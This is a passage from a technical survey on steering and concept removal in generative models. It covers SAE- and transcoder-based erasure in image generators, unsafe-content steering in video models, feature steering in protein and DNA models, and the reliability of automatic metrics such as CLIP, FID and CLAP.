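In a small example, W_old is the single row (2, 1), "Van Gogh" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), so their values are 2 and 1. If the neutral replacement for "Van Gogh" has a value of 0 and "cat" is on the list to keep, the new row is (0, 1), which gives 0 for "Van Gogh" and still gives 1 for "cat". The edit can also damage related concepts that are on neither the list to remove nor the list to keep. If "Monet" is one of these, at (0.6, 0.8), its value falls from 2 to 0.8.

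### SAeUron: suppressing features during denoising

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) removed concepts with SAEs. They ran the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from UnlearnCanvas on 80 prompts for each of 20 objects, using each prompt once without a style and once in each of 50 styles, for 81,600 prompts in total. At all 50 denoising steps, they recorded the activations of two cross-attention blocks in the U-Net's upsampling half, the one that mattered most for styles and the one that mattered most for objects. Each block produces 256 vectors per step, so one image per prompt gives about a billion vectors per block. They trained one SAE for each block on its vectors from every step.

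To choose the features for a concept, they compared images with and without it. If m_i is the average activation of feature i at a given denoising step, its score is

score_i = m_i(with) / Σ_j m_j(with) − m_i(without) / Σ_j m_j(without)

A feature that accounts for 6% of all feature activation in cartoons and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.055. A feature for dark outlines scores 0 if it accounts for 6% in both, however strongly it responds to cartoons. Most features scored close to zero, and Cywiński and Deja selected the ones that scored above a threshold they tuned.

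During generation, the SAE encodes each activation. If a selected feature is more active than its average over the comparison images, the method replaces its activation f_i with

γ × m_i(with) × f_i

where γ is negative. With γ = −1, an average of 2 and a current activation of 3, the new value is −6, so the decoder subtracts the feature's direction instead of adding it. The method then adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The condition on the average protects pictures in which the concept is absent.

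Cywiński and Deja also checked that the selected features respond to the picture and not just to the prompt. They used two features per object to classify objects from the guidance run that has no prompt, which receives the same partly denoised picture as the prompted run. Accuracy was high at most denoising steps, so the features must have detected the object in that picture.

On UnlearnCanvas, ESD removed the target style in 98.58% of images, the best score in the comparison, so SAeUron's lead on styles comes from preserving other content better. The trade-off between removal and preservation is clearer for objects. ESD removed 92.15% of the targets but preserved only 55.78% of the other objects and 44.23% of the styles. Cywiński and Deja rate their results on objects as comparable to the best methods, with more even scores across the measures. SAeUron also performed better when they removed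 six styles one after another.

The method slows generation by about 10%, and collecting the activations takes a lot of storage. It also works less well on concepts missing from the SAE's training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also changes features and leaves the generator's weights alone, but it uses concept labels to train the SAE. According to *SAEmnesia*, this ties each concept to one feature and cuts the search for good settings by 96.67%.

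### BLOCK: replacing the layer between encoder and backbone

Kumar and colleagues moved the intervention to the narrow layer through which the encoded prompt enters the backbone. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder. If x is a vector from the text encoder and y is what the original layer makes of it, the transcoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas this network has to reproduce y. It has 16 times as many features as x has numbers, and 32 of them are active for each token. The training loss is

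L = L_fidelity + (1/8) L_multi + (1/32) L_aux

The first term is the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖² divided by the variance of y. The second is the same error when 128 features may be active, and the third is the error when only dead features may contribute. The second and third terms mainly protect other concepts. On Infinity-2B, the smaller version of Infinity, training with the first term alone gave a style-removal accuracy of 88.6% and kept 59.9% of the objects recognisable. With all three terms, style-removal accuracy was 86.8% and 90.3% of the objects stayed recognisable.

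Training uses only prompts, the text encoder and the original layer, so there is no need to run the image model or record denoising steps. Kumar and colleagues trained the replacement for the main layer on 17,600 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also have a small network that receives a summary of the whole prompt and adjusts activations throughout the backbone. The group replaced this network too, using 330,000 prompts. Training took between 11 and 101 minutes, depending on the generator.

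Feature selection is simpler than in SAeUron. The group takes the features active at the concept's tokens and changes their columns in W_dec so that together they produce the output of an empty token. Suppose "Van Gogh" activates feature 7 with a score of 4, and the empty token activates feature 2 with a score of 1. Column 7 becomes a quarter of column 2, so "Van Gogh" now produces the same output as the empty token.

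This rule applies whether or not other concepts use feature 7. If "Monet" activates the feature with a score of 2, "Monet" now receives half of column 2 instead of the feature's usual contribution. Whether this does much harm has to be tested by experiment.

### How much BLOCK removes and keeps

Kumar and colleagues compared BLOCK with UCE and with LOCOEDIT, the localised weight edit that Basu and colleagues published in 2024. The UnlearnCanvas classifier recognised at most about 6% of the styles in images from these newer generators, so the group used the vision-language model LLaVA instead, with ten styles and 20 objects. LLaVA correctly labelled 84 of 89 images that two people agreed showed the intended style. This check measures how often LLaVA misses a style that is present, but doesn't measure how often it reports a style that is absent.

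The table gives recognition rates in per cent. The rates for removed concepts are 100 minus the published removal accuracy.

| Recognised by LLaVA | Generator | Unedited | LOCOEDIT | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed style | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 38.2 | 30.4 |
| Removed style | FLUX | 31.8 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 11.4 |
| Removed style | Infinity-2B | 38.8 | 18.7 | 31.4 | 13.2 |
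| Removed style | Infinity-8B | 63.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 14.6 |
| Removed object | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 15.6 | 32.0 |
| Removed object | FLUX | 95.3 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Removed object | Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 14.3 | 27.5 | 8.8 |
| Removed object | Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 11.3 | 24.7 | 9.8 |
| Other objects, after removing one | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 93.0 |
| Other objects, after removing one | FLUX | 95.3 | 91.2 | 82.3 | 96.6 |
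| Other objects, after removing one | Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 84.5 |
| Other objects, after removing one | Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 95.7 |

LLaVA recognises the requested style in only 31.8% of images from the unedited FLUX, so a method that did nothing would score about 68% on style-removal accuracy. BLOCK scores 88.6% and UCE 67.4%. BLOCK cuts recognition by almost two thirds, to 11.4%, while the two older methods appear to remove nothing.

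UCE removes objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5 more completely than BLOCK, but it damages more of the other objects. Its results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX may understate what closed-form edits can do, because UCE assumes that every layer receives the encoder's original text vectors, which is not true of these two multimodal DiTs. Kumar and colleagues adapted LOCOEDIT for this reason but applied UCE in its original form. The comparison is fairer on Infinity, where the text vectors stay fixed, and BLOCK still outperforms UCE on both versions of that model.

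BLOCK has a much smaller lead over SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its removal accuracy is 69.6% for styles and 68.0% for objects, compared with 66.5% and 64.5% for SAeUron, which was designed for U-Nets.

Images of other subjects also stay close to the original quality. HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences, scores Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 8.63 unedited, 8.31 after BLOCK and 6.19 after UCE. BLOCK stays closest to the unedited score on all four generators. The pictures are still good, but they differ from those the unedited generator makes. With BLOCK, the Fréchet Inception Distance between edited and unedited images is 51.9 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90.9 for Infinity-2B, where UCE does better with 77.6.

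Like SAeUron, BLOCK depends on which concepts its features represent. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on only five of the ten styles, removal accuracy was 71.2% for those five and 52.6% for the others. With no intervention, removal accuracy would be about 38%.

### Removing one concept after another

Developers may receive removal requests over months, so the group also removed up to ten concepts one after another. They scored each method by averaging removal and retention. For objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B, LOCOEDIT lost more than 30 points as the number of removals grew. On FLUX, both older methods lost about 15 to 20 points by the tenth removal. BLOCK's score declined slowly and stayed above 70% on every generator. The pattern was the same for styles.

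The older methods start each new edit from weights that previous edits have changed, so errors accumulate. BLOCK redirects columns of W_dec, and the result is the same whether a developer redirects them one concept at a time or all together. UCE users can avoid part of the problem by solving for all ten concepts at once from the original weights. Both older methods did better when the concepts were edited together, though BLOCK's lead still widened as the number of concepts grew.

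### Removed from the model, or only out of reach?

Kumar and colleagues call BLOCK's removal persistent even when users have full access to the weights. BLOCK's transcoder replaces a layer that the generator needs to run, whereas SAeUron attaches its SAE to an unchanged generator. The claim rests on this difference in construction, not on an experiment in which someone changed the weights afterwards. Cywiński and Deja point out that researchers have sometimes recovered concepts that earlier methods had supposedly removed. Persistence matters mainly for generators that developers edit before release, since unedited versions of these four are already in circulation.

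BLOCK prevents access to a concept without changing the backbone's weights, so whatever allowed them to generate images in Van Gogh's style remains. Basu and colleagues' edits to Stable Diffusion's text encoder have the same limit. UCE changes the backbone, but only the matrices that take the text as input. Like BLOCK, SAeUron leaves the weights unchanged, but it works on the image activations, so it can act on a concept even when the prompt doesn't use its usual name.

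Blocking access to a style may be enough for a company that offers images through a website, but it would not show that the model no longer contains the style. UnlearnCanvas (Zhang et al.) can't settle whether the model still contains it either, because it defines removal by what the generator produces when a prompt asks for the concept.

### Unsafe content in video

In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress unsafe content, a much broader concept than a style, in nine video diffusion models. For each model, they generated videos from 500 prompts likely to produce such content and had a classifier label the results safe or unsafe. They averaged the activations over all tokens and the first half of the denoising steps, then computed the direction most strongly associated with the labels. With two labels, this is the direction from the unsafe average to the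 safe one. REINS is therefore similar to a contrastive vector, but computed from labelled videos instead of paired prompts.

During the first half of denoising, REINS adds this direction to every token at one layer, in both guidance runs. It then rescales the activations so that each activation dimension keeps its overall magnitude across the tokens. The direction separated safe from unsafe videos better in later layers, but steering worked best about halfway through the network. Steering in late layers made the videos collapse, and the classifier rated the collapsed videos as safe, so a high safety rate alone does not show that steering worked.

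Steering with REINS raised the average share of safe videos across the nine models from 51% to 74% on the SafeSora benchmark and from 25% to 46% on SafeWatch-Bench. Gains on SafeWatch-Bench ranged from 6 percentage points for Mochi-1 to 52 for the image-to-video version of LTX-Video. An ordinary prompt filter came fairly close to REINS in a comparison on Wan 2.1 with SafeSora prompts. There, 52% of videos were safe without protection, 67% with the filter (counting blocked prompts as safe) and 72% with REINS.

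*Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* builds a similar direction into the weights with a closed-form edit, using only five pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The edit reportedly reduced unsafe videos by an average of 36.3% and 58.2%. REINS's averages correspond to reductions of about 46% and 28%, but on different sets of models.

A second model compared the quality of steered and unsteered videos, where 50% means a tie. For motion, steered videos won 49% of comparisons on SafeSora and 62% on SafeWatch-Bench. For visual quality, they won 39% on SafeSora and 47% on SafeWatch-Bench. With the three image-to-video models, steered videos won only 12% to 20% of the visual quality comparisons on SafeSora.

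All these prompts came from safety benchmarks, and Kundu and colleagues give no separate results for harmless prompts, so REINS has not been put to the second test of removal. It may well fail that test, because it shifts every token of every video by the same amount, whether or not the video contains anything unsafe. About half of the SafeSora videos were safe before steering, so comparing them with their steered versions would be a simple first check.

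## Do the methods work on protein and DNA models?

A protein's sequence doesn't reveal what the protein does, so researchers rely on three grades of proof.

The weakest evidence is a computed score, a number that a formula or a trained predictor assigns to the sequence. A structure prediction is stronger. ESMFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a chain and estimates how reliable that prediction is. The strongest evidence is a laboratory measurement, which requires making the protein and testing whether it folds, binds or speeds up a reaction. These kinds of evidence can conflict. A chain made only of leucine scores very high on hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, but nobody would expect it to work as an enzyme.

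### Where protein models resemble language models

Most of the studies below use ESM-2, a transformer with an ordinary residual stream, so probes, steering vectors and SAEs need far fewer changes than they do for an image generator. But ESM-2 fills in hidden positions, so it is mainly a model for representing proteins rather than generating them. To generate proteins with it, researchers hide some positions, sample replacements from its predictions, and repeat.

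Other models generate proteins directly. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz, 2025) describes both autoregressive models, such as ProtGPT2, and diffusion models that denoise the coordinates of a protein's atoms.

Attention maps gave some evidence that protein models learn biology from sequences alone. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the high-confidence attention weights connect amino acids that are close in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. Up to 51% of attention goes to binding sites, compared with 4.8% by chance. These results are only correlations, like the heat maps of image generators.

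### Features for sites, domains and families

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained SAEs on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, using a million random protein sequences. Some features matched helices, short conserved motifs or whole domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). Many were unexpectedly specific. The group found several features for helices, such as one for the start of a helix and one for helices buried inside the protein.

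Many features responded strongly to only one protein family. One was active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and barely active on similar helices elsewhere. The group counted a feature as family-specific if it predicted whether a protein belongs to a family with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of family members that the feature finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If both are 70%, F1 is 0.7. Family-specific features were most common in the early to middle layers, and SAEs with fewer active features per token had more of them.

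Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE features and on ESM-2's own activations to predict a protein's heat stability, its location in the cell, and whether hamster cells can produce it. The two kinds of probe scored similarly. The SAE probes did better in most layers on only one task, telling helices and strands from the rest of the chain.

The group also increased a family-specific feature and ran the rest of ESM-2 on the altered activation. The resulting sequence changed least at positions that evolution has conserved. This computed result is weak evidence that the feature controls the family, because ESM-2's predictions are probably most certain at conserved positions, and many other changes to the activation might also alter those positions least.

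The other main SAE study of ESM-2 is *InterPLM* (2024) by Simon and Zou, which *Nature Methods* published in 2025. They matched features to the expert annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. They also used features that matched known sites to identify where annotations may be missing from the database.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, later tested how well individual features from the released InterPLM set identify 110 Swiss-Prot annotations, such as domains and chemically modified sites. For each annotation, they chose the best feature on one half of the proteins and measured its AUC on the other half. AUC is the probability that an amino acid with the annotation gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They ran the same test on ESM-2's neurons and on single numbers in its residual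 stream.

| Single unit | Small ESM-2 (8 million) | Larger ESM-2 (650 million) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Feed-forward neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Number in the residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 |

SAE features identify annotated sites well, but so do the network's original neurons. The gap between them should be much larger if superposition made single neurons useless for finding concepts. However, the result may depend on the measure. Simon and Zou used a domain-adjusted F1 score, which Hinjos and Urcelay did not compute for all 110 annotations.

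### ProtSAE: annotations during training

In all these experiments, researchers trained the SAE and then looked up the meaning of its features. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead reserved a feature for each concept from the start. They used the largest version of ESM-2, which has 15 billion parameters, and took their labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. The dataset has 77,647 proteins whose annotations rest on experimental or similarly strong evidence.

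A linear probe learns to predict each concept from the activations. The SAE's encoder then uses the probe's weights for the reserved features, multiplied by a positive number that training can adjust:

encoder weights for concept i = exp(r_i) × probe weights for concept i

The SAE's reconstruction loss can change r_i but not the probe's weights. When the group let the loss change the weights too, reconstruction improved slightly, but the features became much worse at predicting their concepts. The directions that best reconstruct an activation therefore differ from those that best match the Gene Ontology.

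When the probe predicts that a concept is present, the method raises the score of that concept's reserved feature to at least the average score of the unlabelled features, so that the feature affects the decoder's output. Training also includes relations between concepts, such as "binding" being a kind of "molecular function". Removing these relations lowered both prediction accuracy and reconstruction quality.

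The table gives averages over the three parts of the Gene Ontology. F_max is the highest F1 score across all detection thresholds, and AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Higher is better for all three measures.

| Method | F_max | AUC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.565 | 0.379 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2 | 0.537 | 0.751 | 0.522 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.797 | 0.487 |

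ProtSAE's large lead over the ordinary SAE comes mostly from the labels, because a plain linear probe has a similar lead. ProtSAE does only slightly better than the probe overall, and does worse on AUPR. Unlike a probe, though, ProtSAE has a decoder, so a researcher can raise a labelled feature and pass the result back to ESM-2. With 1,000 active features, its reconstructed activations preserve about 97% of ESM-2's performance on its own task, nearly matching the ordinary SAE's 98%.

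Liu and colleagues tested steering on seven concepts, including "response to bacterium" and "mitochondrial translation". They took proteins related to each concept, hid half of the amino acids, and had ESM-2 fill the gaps with and without the feature raised. ESMFold predicted the structures, and the search program Foldseek compared them with natural proteins that have the concept. With steering, the structures became more similar to the natural ones, and ESMFold's confidence rose. They also steered towards a protein that represses genes by binding to DNA. The result resembled a natural protein with that annotation (a structural similarity of 0.829, where 1 means identical), although the two shared only 30% of their sequence.

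This evidence reaches the level of a structure predictor's assessment, but the task was easier than designing a protein from scratch. The group hid the half of the sequence that the probe scored as least relevant to the concept and left the most relevant half in place. The test therefore shows that steering helps ESM-2 complete a protein when the remaining sequence already partly encodes its function. The group compared steered sequences with unsteered ones, but not with sequences steered by an ordinary SAE feature or a contrastive vector.

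### Generative latent priors

To limit the damage from strong steering, Hinjos and Urcelay added a generative latent prior to ESM-2, adapting a method that other researchers had introduced for language models. The prior is a small flow-matching model that is trained like an image generator, except that each training example is the activation h of one amino acid at one layer. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a realistic activation, or clean up one that is only partly noise. They trained the prior for the small ESM-2, which they used for steering, on 500 million activations. Its samples were close to real activations but still distinguishable. Their Fréchet distance from real activations was 2.4 times the distance between two sets of real ones.

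For steering, they first computed an ordinary contrastive vector from the proteins in the top and bottom quarters for a property. They scaled it to the length of a typical activation, added α times the result to h, and restored h to its original length. The push therefore changes only the activation's direction. One round of generation then goes as follows:

1. Hide a random 10% of the amino acids.
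2. Run ESM-2 up to layer 4 and push the activations at the hidden positions.
3. Mix each pushed activation with noise, giving the noise a weight of 0.7, and let the prior remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Run the remaining layers and sample new amino acids for the hidden positions.

After 30 rounds, about 96% of the positions have been hidden at least once. Ordinary steering follows the same procedure without the third step, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the prior.

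They steered hydrophobicity, electric charge and an instability index both up and down, with 40 starting proteins per direction. The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down, after subtracting the changes that occurred without steering. Differences are measured in standard deviations of each property among natural sequences.

| Property | α = 0.257, ordinary | α = 0.257, with prior | α = 0.642, ordinary | α = 0.642, with prior |
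|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability index | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

At the moderate strength, steering with the prior changed hydrophobicity, instability and charge, while ordinary steering had no statistically clear effect on hydrophobicity or instability. At the highest strength, ordinary steering also worked, and its effect on charge was nearly as large as that of steering with the prior.

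It is not clear why the prior helps so much. Later layers may respond weakly to an unrealistic activation, and the prior may help by making it realistic enough for them to respond normally. But the third step also gives the pushed activation a weight of only 0.3 in the mixture, which may erase details of the original protein that would otherwise counteract the push.

The prior also made sequences more hydrophobic at α = 0, whether or not they started out hydrophobic. The increase was about 1.8 standard deviations larger than with the same procedure without the prior. Leucine and valine became more common, and charged amino acids became rarer. A researcher who tested only steering toward higher hydrophobicity would have attributed this change to the steering vector.

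### Better scores, worse proteins

All three properties are computed scores. Hydrophobicity here is the average of a fixed value for each amino acid, so replacing charged amino acids with leucine is enough to raise it. Hinjos and Urcelay therefore also used ESMFold to predict the structure of every sequence, which is the next grade of proof.

Both kinds of steering gave poor results. ESMFold's confidence in the overall fold, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged between 0.37 and 0.65 for the six sets of starting proteins. After 30 rounds of hiding and sampling, it fell to between 0.23 and 0.32 even with no push and no prior, and steering hardly lowered it further. The drop came from rewriting nearly the whole protein. Confidence stayed close to its starting level only when the procedure rewrote no more than about 15% of the protein.

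Beam search, a gentler procedure, avoided most of this damage but steered weakly. It makes a fixed number of single substitutions while keeping the sequence as probable as possible under ESM-2. With 50 substitutions, confidence was 0.41, compared with 0.29 after the 30 rounds. But hydrophobicity differed by only 0.51 points between steering up and steering down, compared with 3.99 after the 30 rounds.

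The prior did make the activations more realistic by its own measure. At the highest strength, the push doubled the prior's prediction error on an activation from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction brought it down to 0.94. This test is partly circular, because the same prior was used to make the correction and to measure the error. An edit in this kind of generator can last only through the amino acids it changes, and once ESM-2 had turned the activations into amino acids and processed the finished sequence again, the corrected proteins looked no more typical than the uncorrected ones.

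Hinjos and Urcelay also tried to produce four structural elements by fixing an InterPLM feature at a high value, starting from random sequences of 25 to 40 amino acids. Without the prior, the share of the chain in helices rose from 54% to 72–76%. With it, the share was already 77% before they raised any feature, and the feature added at most three percentage points. Strands remained rare. The zinc finger, a small fold in which four amino acids hold a zinc ion, never formed completely, although the chosen feature detects natural zinc fingers with an F1 of 0.907.

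So in proteins too, a feature that detects a concept well may be unable to produce it. A plausible reason is that the same push at every position can't place particular amino acids at particular distances from one another, as a zinc finger requires. A helix depends mostly on neighbouring amino acids, so making the right ones more likely is enough.

The prior may be more useful for detecting concepts than for controlling them. Its best single unit for each of the 110 Swiss-Prot annotations had an average AUC of 0.903 for the small ESM-2 and 0.932 for the larger one, higher than any in the earlier table. But the prior had more units to choose from, because Hinjos and Urcelay read it at three noise levels. For most annotations, a probe that combined up to 20 SAE features did just as well, so the prior mainly gathers information into one unit that the SAE spreads over several features.

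### Models that predict or generate structure

Interventions on structure models are rarer. The most detailed example is *FoldSAE* (Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues, 2025), which steers RFdiffusion. This diffusion model generates a protein's backbone, the chain of atoms without the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another. A second model, ProteinMPNN, then chooses amino acids to fit the backbone.

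To find a place to intervene, the group removed one of RFdiffusion's 36 blocks at a time, passing on the previous block's output instead. Without a block called main_04, the model could no longer produce helices. Removing this block also changed the distribution of surface exposure more than removing any other. The group trained an SAE on the block's activations from 1,200 generated backbones, with one vector per amino acid position at every denoising step. Linear probes on the SAE's features distinguished helices from everything else with an AUC of 0.94 and strands with 0.93, even when the group used a single probe for all denoising steps. For positions with high surface exposure, the AUC was 0.82.

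The group also used the probes to select which features to steer. To add helices, they multiplied the scores of features that favour helices by 1 + λ and the scores of features that oppose them by 1 − λ. They skipped positions that the probe already classified as helix, much as Gaintseva and colleagues corrected only the image patches that showed the unwanted concept. They also added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. As λ rose, the share of helices increased steadily and the share of strands fell. Steering different features of the same SAE also made backbones more exposed. Making them more compact worked less well, perhaps because RFdiffusion was trained on natural proteins, which are already compact.

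Backbones steered for helices or strands stayed statistically similar to unsteered ones up to a steering strength of about 0.4 in either direction. Beyond that, the share of successful designs fell and the structures began to collapse. The safe range of strengths was narrower for surface exposure.

These scores are computed from the generated coordinates, so they show that steering changes the backbone RFdiffusion generates, but not that a real chain would fold into it. The surface measurements are also rough because a backbone has no side chains, which make up much of a protein's surface. Szymczak and colleagues did not compare the SAE with a plain contrastive vector, so it is unclear whether the SAE was necessary.

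In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Parsan and colleagues studied ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's activations. They used SAE features to steer the predictions towards more hydrophobic shapes, as Stocco and colleagues describe. This can reveal which features ESMFold relies on. But if the sequence stays the same, the steered structure is only a different prediction for the same protein.

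### DNA models

DNA has only four letters, even fewer than proteins. Evo 2, the best-known DNA model, generates sequences autoregressively, as most language models do. Its developers analysed it with an SAE in 2025 and reported features that match the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, binding sites for proteins that regulate genes, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. These matches are evidence that concepts can be read from the activations, but the zinc-finger result suggests that raising one of these features might not make Evo 2 generate the corresponding DNA.

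Users can influence what Evo 2 generates without changing its activations, because its training included labels for the group of organisms a sequence comes from. Stocco and colleagues class this as conditioning through the prompt. To show that a feature gives comparable control, a researcher would have to increase its activation during generation and check the new DNA with a separate program or, better, in living cells.

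### Steering against fine-tuning

There is currently much stronger evidence for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than for activation steering. Stocco and colleagues report that fine-tuned models have produced enzymes, gene editors and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, with laboratory measurements to shift an ESM-based generator towards brighter versions of a fluorescent protein. Reinforcement learning has also helped design molecules that block the cancer-related receptor EGFR at low-nanomolar concentrations.

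The steering results for proteins are based on computed scores or structure predictors. In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, for example, fixing SAE features at chosen values or switching them off during generation raised the predicted activity of enzymes. Steering is likely to produce some unusual sequences, and predictors can be wrong about those.

Hinjos and Urcelay compared their prior only with ordinary steering, so this difference in evidence doesn't prove that fine-tuning is better. A contrastive vector needs only two groups of proteins that differ in a property. Fine-tuning needs a carefully chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score new proteins, which Stocco and colleagues consider the main obstacle. But steering can only use what a model has already learned. The model may have no suitable direction to steer along for a property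 that hardly occurs in nature, such as extreme heat stability in an enzyme from an organism that lives at moderate temperatures. Fine-tuning could teach it one.

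## How can one tell that an intervention did what it was meant to do?

Biologists can find out whether a designed protein works by making and testing it. The corresponding test for an image or a song is to ask people, but a steering experiment can produce thousands of outputs, so researchers usually use another neural network to evaluate them.

### Judging images

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The CLIP score of an image vector i and a text vector t is the cosine of the angle between them:

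score = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

The score is a single number for the whole image. If the score for "bicycle" rises after steering, the image may contain a bicycle, or it may only look more like a place where people cycle.

The CLIP score correlates only loosely with human judgement. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared it with people's ratings of how well generated pictures matched their prompts and found a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between different people's ratings. In *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025), where judging a picture requires knowledge that the prompt doesn't spell out, the score's rank correlation with human judgement was only 0.11, the lowest of the scores tested. Scores trained on human preferences, such as ImageReward and PickScore, did better.

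The CLIP score can also rise while a picture gets worse, which matters for steering because strong edits damage images. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) applied five edits in a row to generated images. The average CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale, while the quality people perceived fell by 44.2%.

LPIPS measures how different two images look. It runs both through an image-recognition network, compares the activations at matching positions in several layers, and averages the weighted squared differences. LPIPS counts intended changes as well as unintended ones. Turning a green dress red increases the distance even if nothing else changes, so it is better to measure LPIPS only outside the dress.

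The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It takes activations from the image classifier Inception, then compares the two sets' means m and covariance matrices C:

FID = ‖m_1 − m_2‖² + Tr(C_1 + C_2 − 2(C_1 C_2)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If each activation were a single number with standard deviation s, the formula would reduce to (m_1 − m_2)² + (s_1 − s_2)². FID ignores which image came from which prompt, so if an edit turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the FID could be near zero even though every picture was wrong. *EMoE* (2025) adds that FID needs many samples and inherits Inception's biases, just as the CLIP score inherits CLIP's.

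FID agrees only moderately with human judgment, even when comparing sets. In *RA-ClipScore* (2026), participants chose which of two sets better matched the diversity of a reference set. Their choices correlated at 0.50 with FID, 0.53 with LPIPS and 0.49 with the CLIP score.

A classifier trained for one concept gives a more specific answer, but it may fail on outputs from a new generator, as the UnlearnCanvas style classifier did on FLUX and Infinity. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt in *D-Scope*, so they trained a separate classifier for each generator and tested style removal only on ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably.

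Many researchers now use a vision-language model to judge whether an intervention worked. In *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark for scientific figures, two such models, GPT-4o and Gemini, scored 46 pairs of images. Their scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63, depending on what they were judging. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the scores were right, because both models could make the same mistake. The comparison with human experts was still under way.

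### Judging music

CLAP measures how well a sound matches a text, as CLIP does for images. *Human-CLAP* (2025) uses a common version of the score that replaces negative values with zero, so a steered track whose raw score rises from −0.2 to −0.05 shows no gain.

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of metrics with listeners' judgments. The study used 6,000 clips from 12 music generators and collected 15,600 choices between two clips from more than 2,500 people. For half of the choices, listeners picked the clip that better fitted three tags, such as a genre, an instrument and a mood. Scores from versions of CLAP trained on music matched the listeners' choices best.

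That correlation was between average scores for whole generators, so it supports using CLAP to rank generators. In a steering experiment, CLAP must detect a small difference between two versions of one track, which is harder. *Amuse* (2024) found that CLAP agreed with listeners on 48.67% of pairs of clips, no better than chance. The clips were synthetic renderings, which the paper suggests CLAP could not represent properly.

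Automatic scores may also be unreliable for singing. *YuE* (2025) introduces a song generator that people rated highly for following instructions. CLaMP 3, a newer scoring model, gave it the highest score of the systems compared, but CLAP gave it a low one. The paper suggests that CLAP's training data may have included too little singing.

MuQ scores music against text in the same way, with encoders trained on music. The choice between MuQ and CLAP can change which method seems best. In the music-steering comparison by Staniszewski and colleagues, Concept Sliders came second under CLAP and fourth under MuQ. The group used LPAPS, the audio counterpart of LPIPS, to measure how much a track had changed, but LPAPS also counts the intended change.

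Fréchet distances have the same weakness in music. Grötschla and colleagues calculated them with several audio encoders, and most of the resulting distances ranked Riffusion last of 12 generators, although listeners ranked it seventh.

One remedy is to score each quality separately. *MusicEval* (2025) collected 13,740 ratings from 14 music teachers and students, who scored the overall musical impression separately from the match with the prompt. A pleasant track that ignores its prompt can therefore still get a low score for the match. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) turns a prompt into questions about single attributes and uses a separate model to check the answer to each. If steering is meant to add a piano, one could use such questions to check that a piano is present and that the tempo hasn't changed.

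### Circular scores, chosen examples and unequal edits

An automatic judge is least reliable when it shares a component with the system it evaluates. For example, Stable Diffusion 1 encodes prompts with CLIP. If CLIP gives "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" nearly the same vector, the generator may draw the wrong scene and the CLIP score may not reflect the mistake. A judge trained on different data is less likely to miss the same errors.

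Circularity is worse when one probe both supplies the steering direction and measures the result, as in Alam's video experiment. It can also come from how the data are selected. In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) steered YuE2, a model that writes a musical score before it produces the sound. For each of five styles, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and neurons. They kept only lyrics for which the versions prompted in all five styles passed checks by CLAP and the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, then used the same two models to judge the steered songs. The circuits may therefore reproduce what these models classify as funk or country rather than what listeners would. Yu and colleagues also ran a listening test, which avoids this problem.

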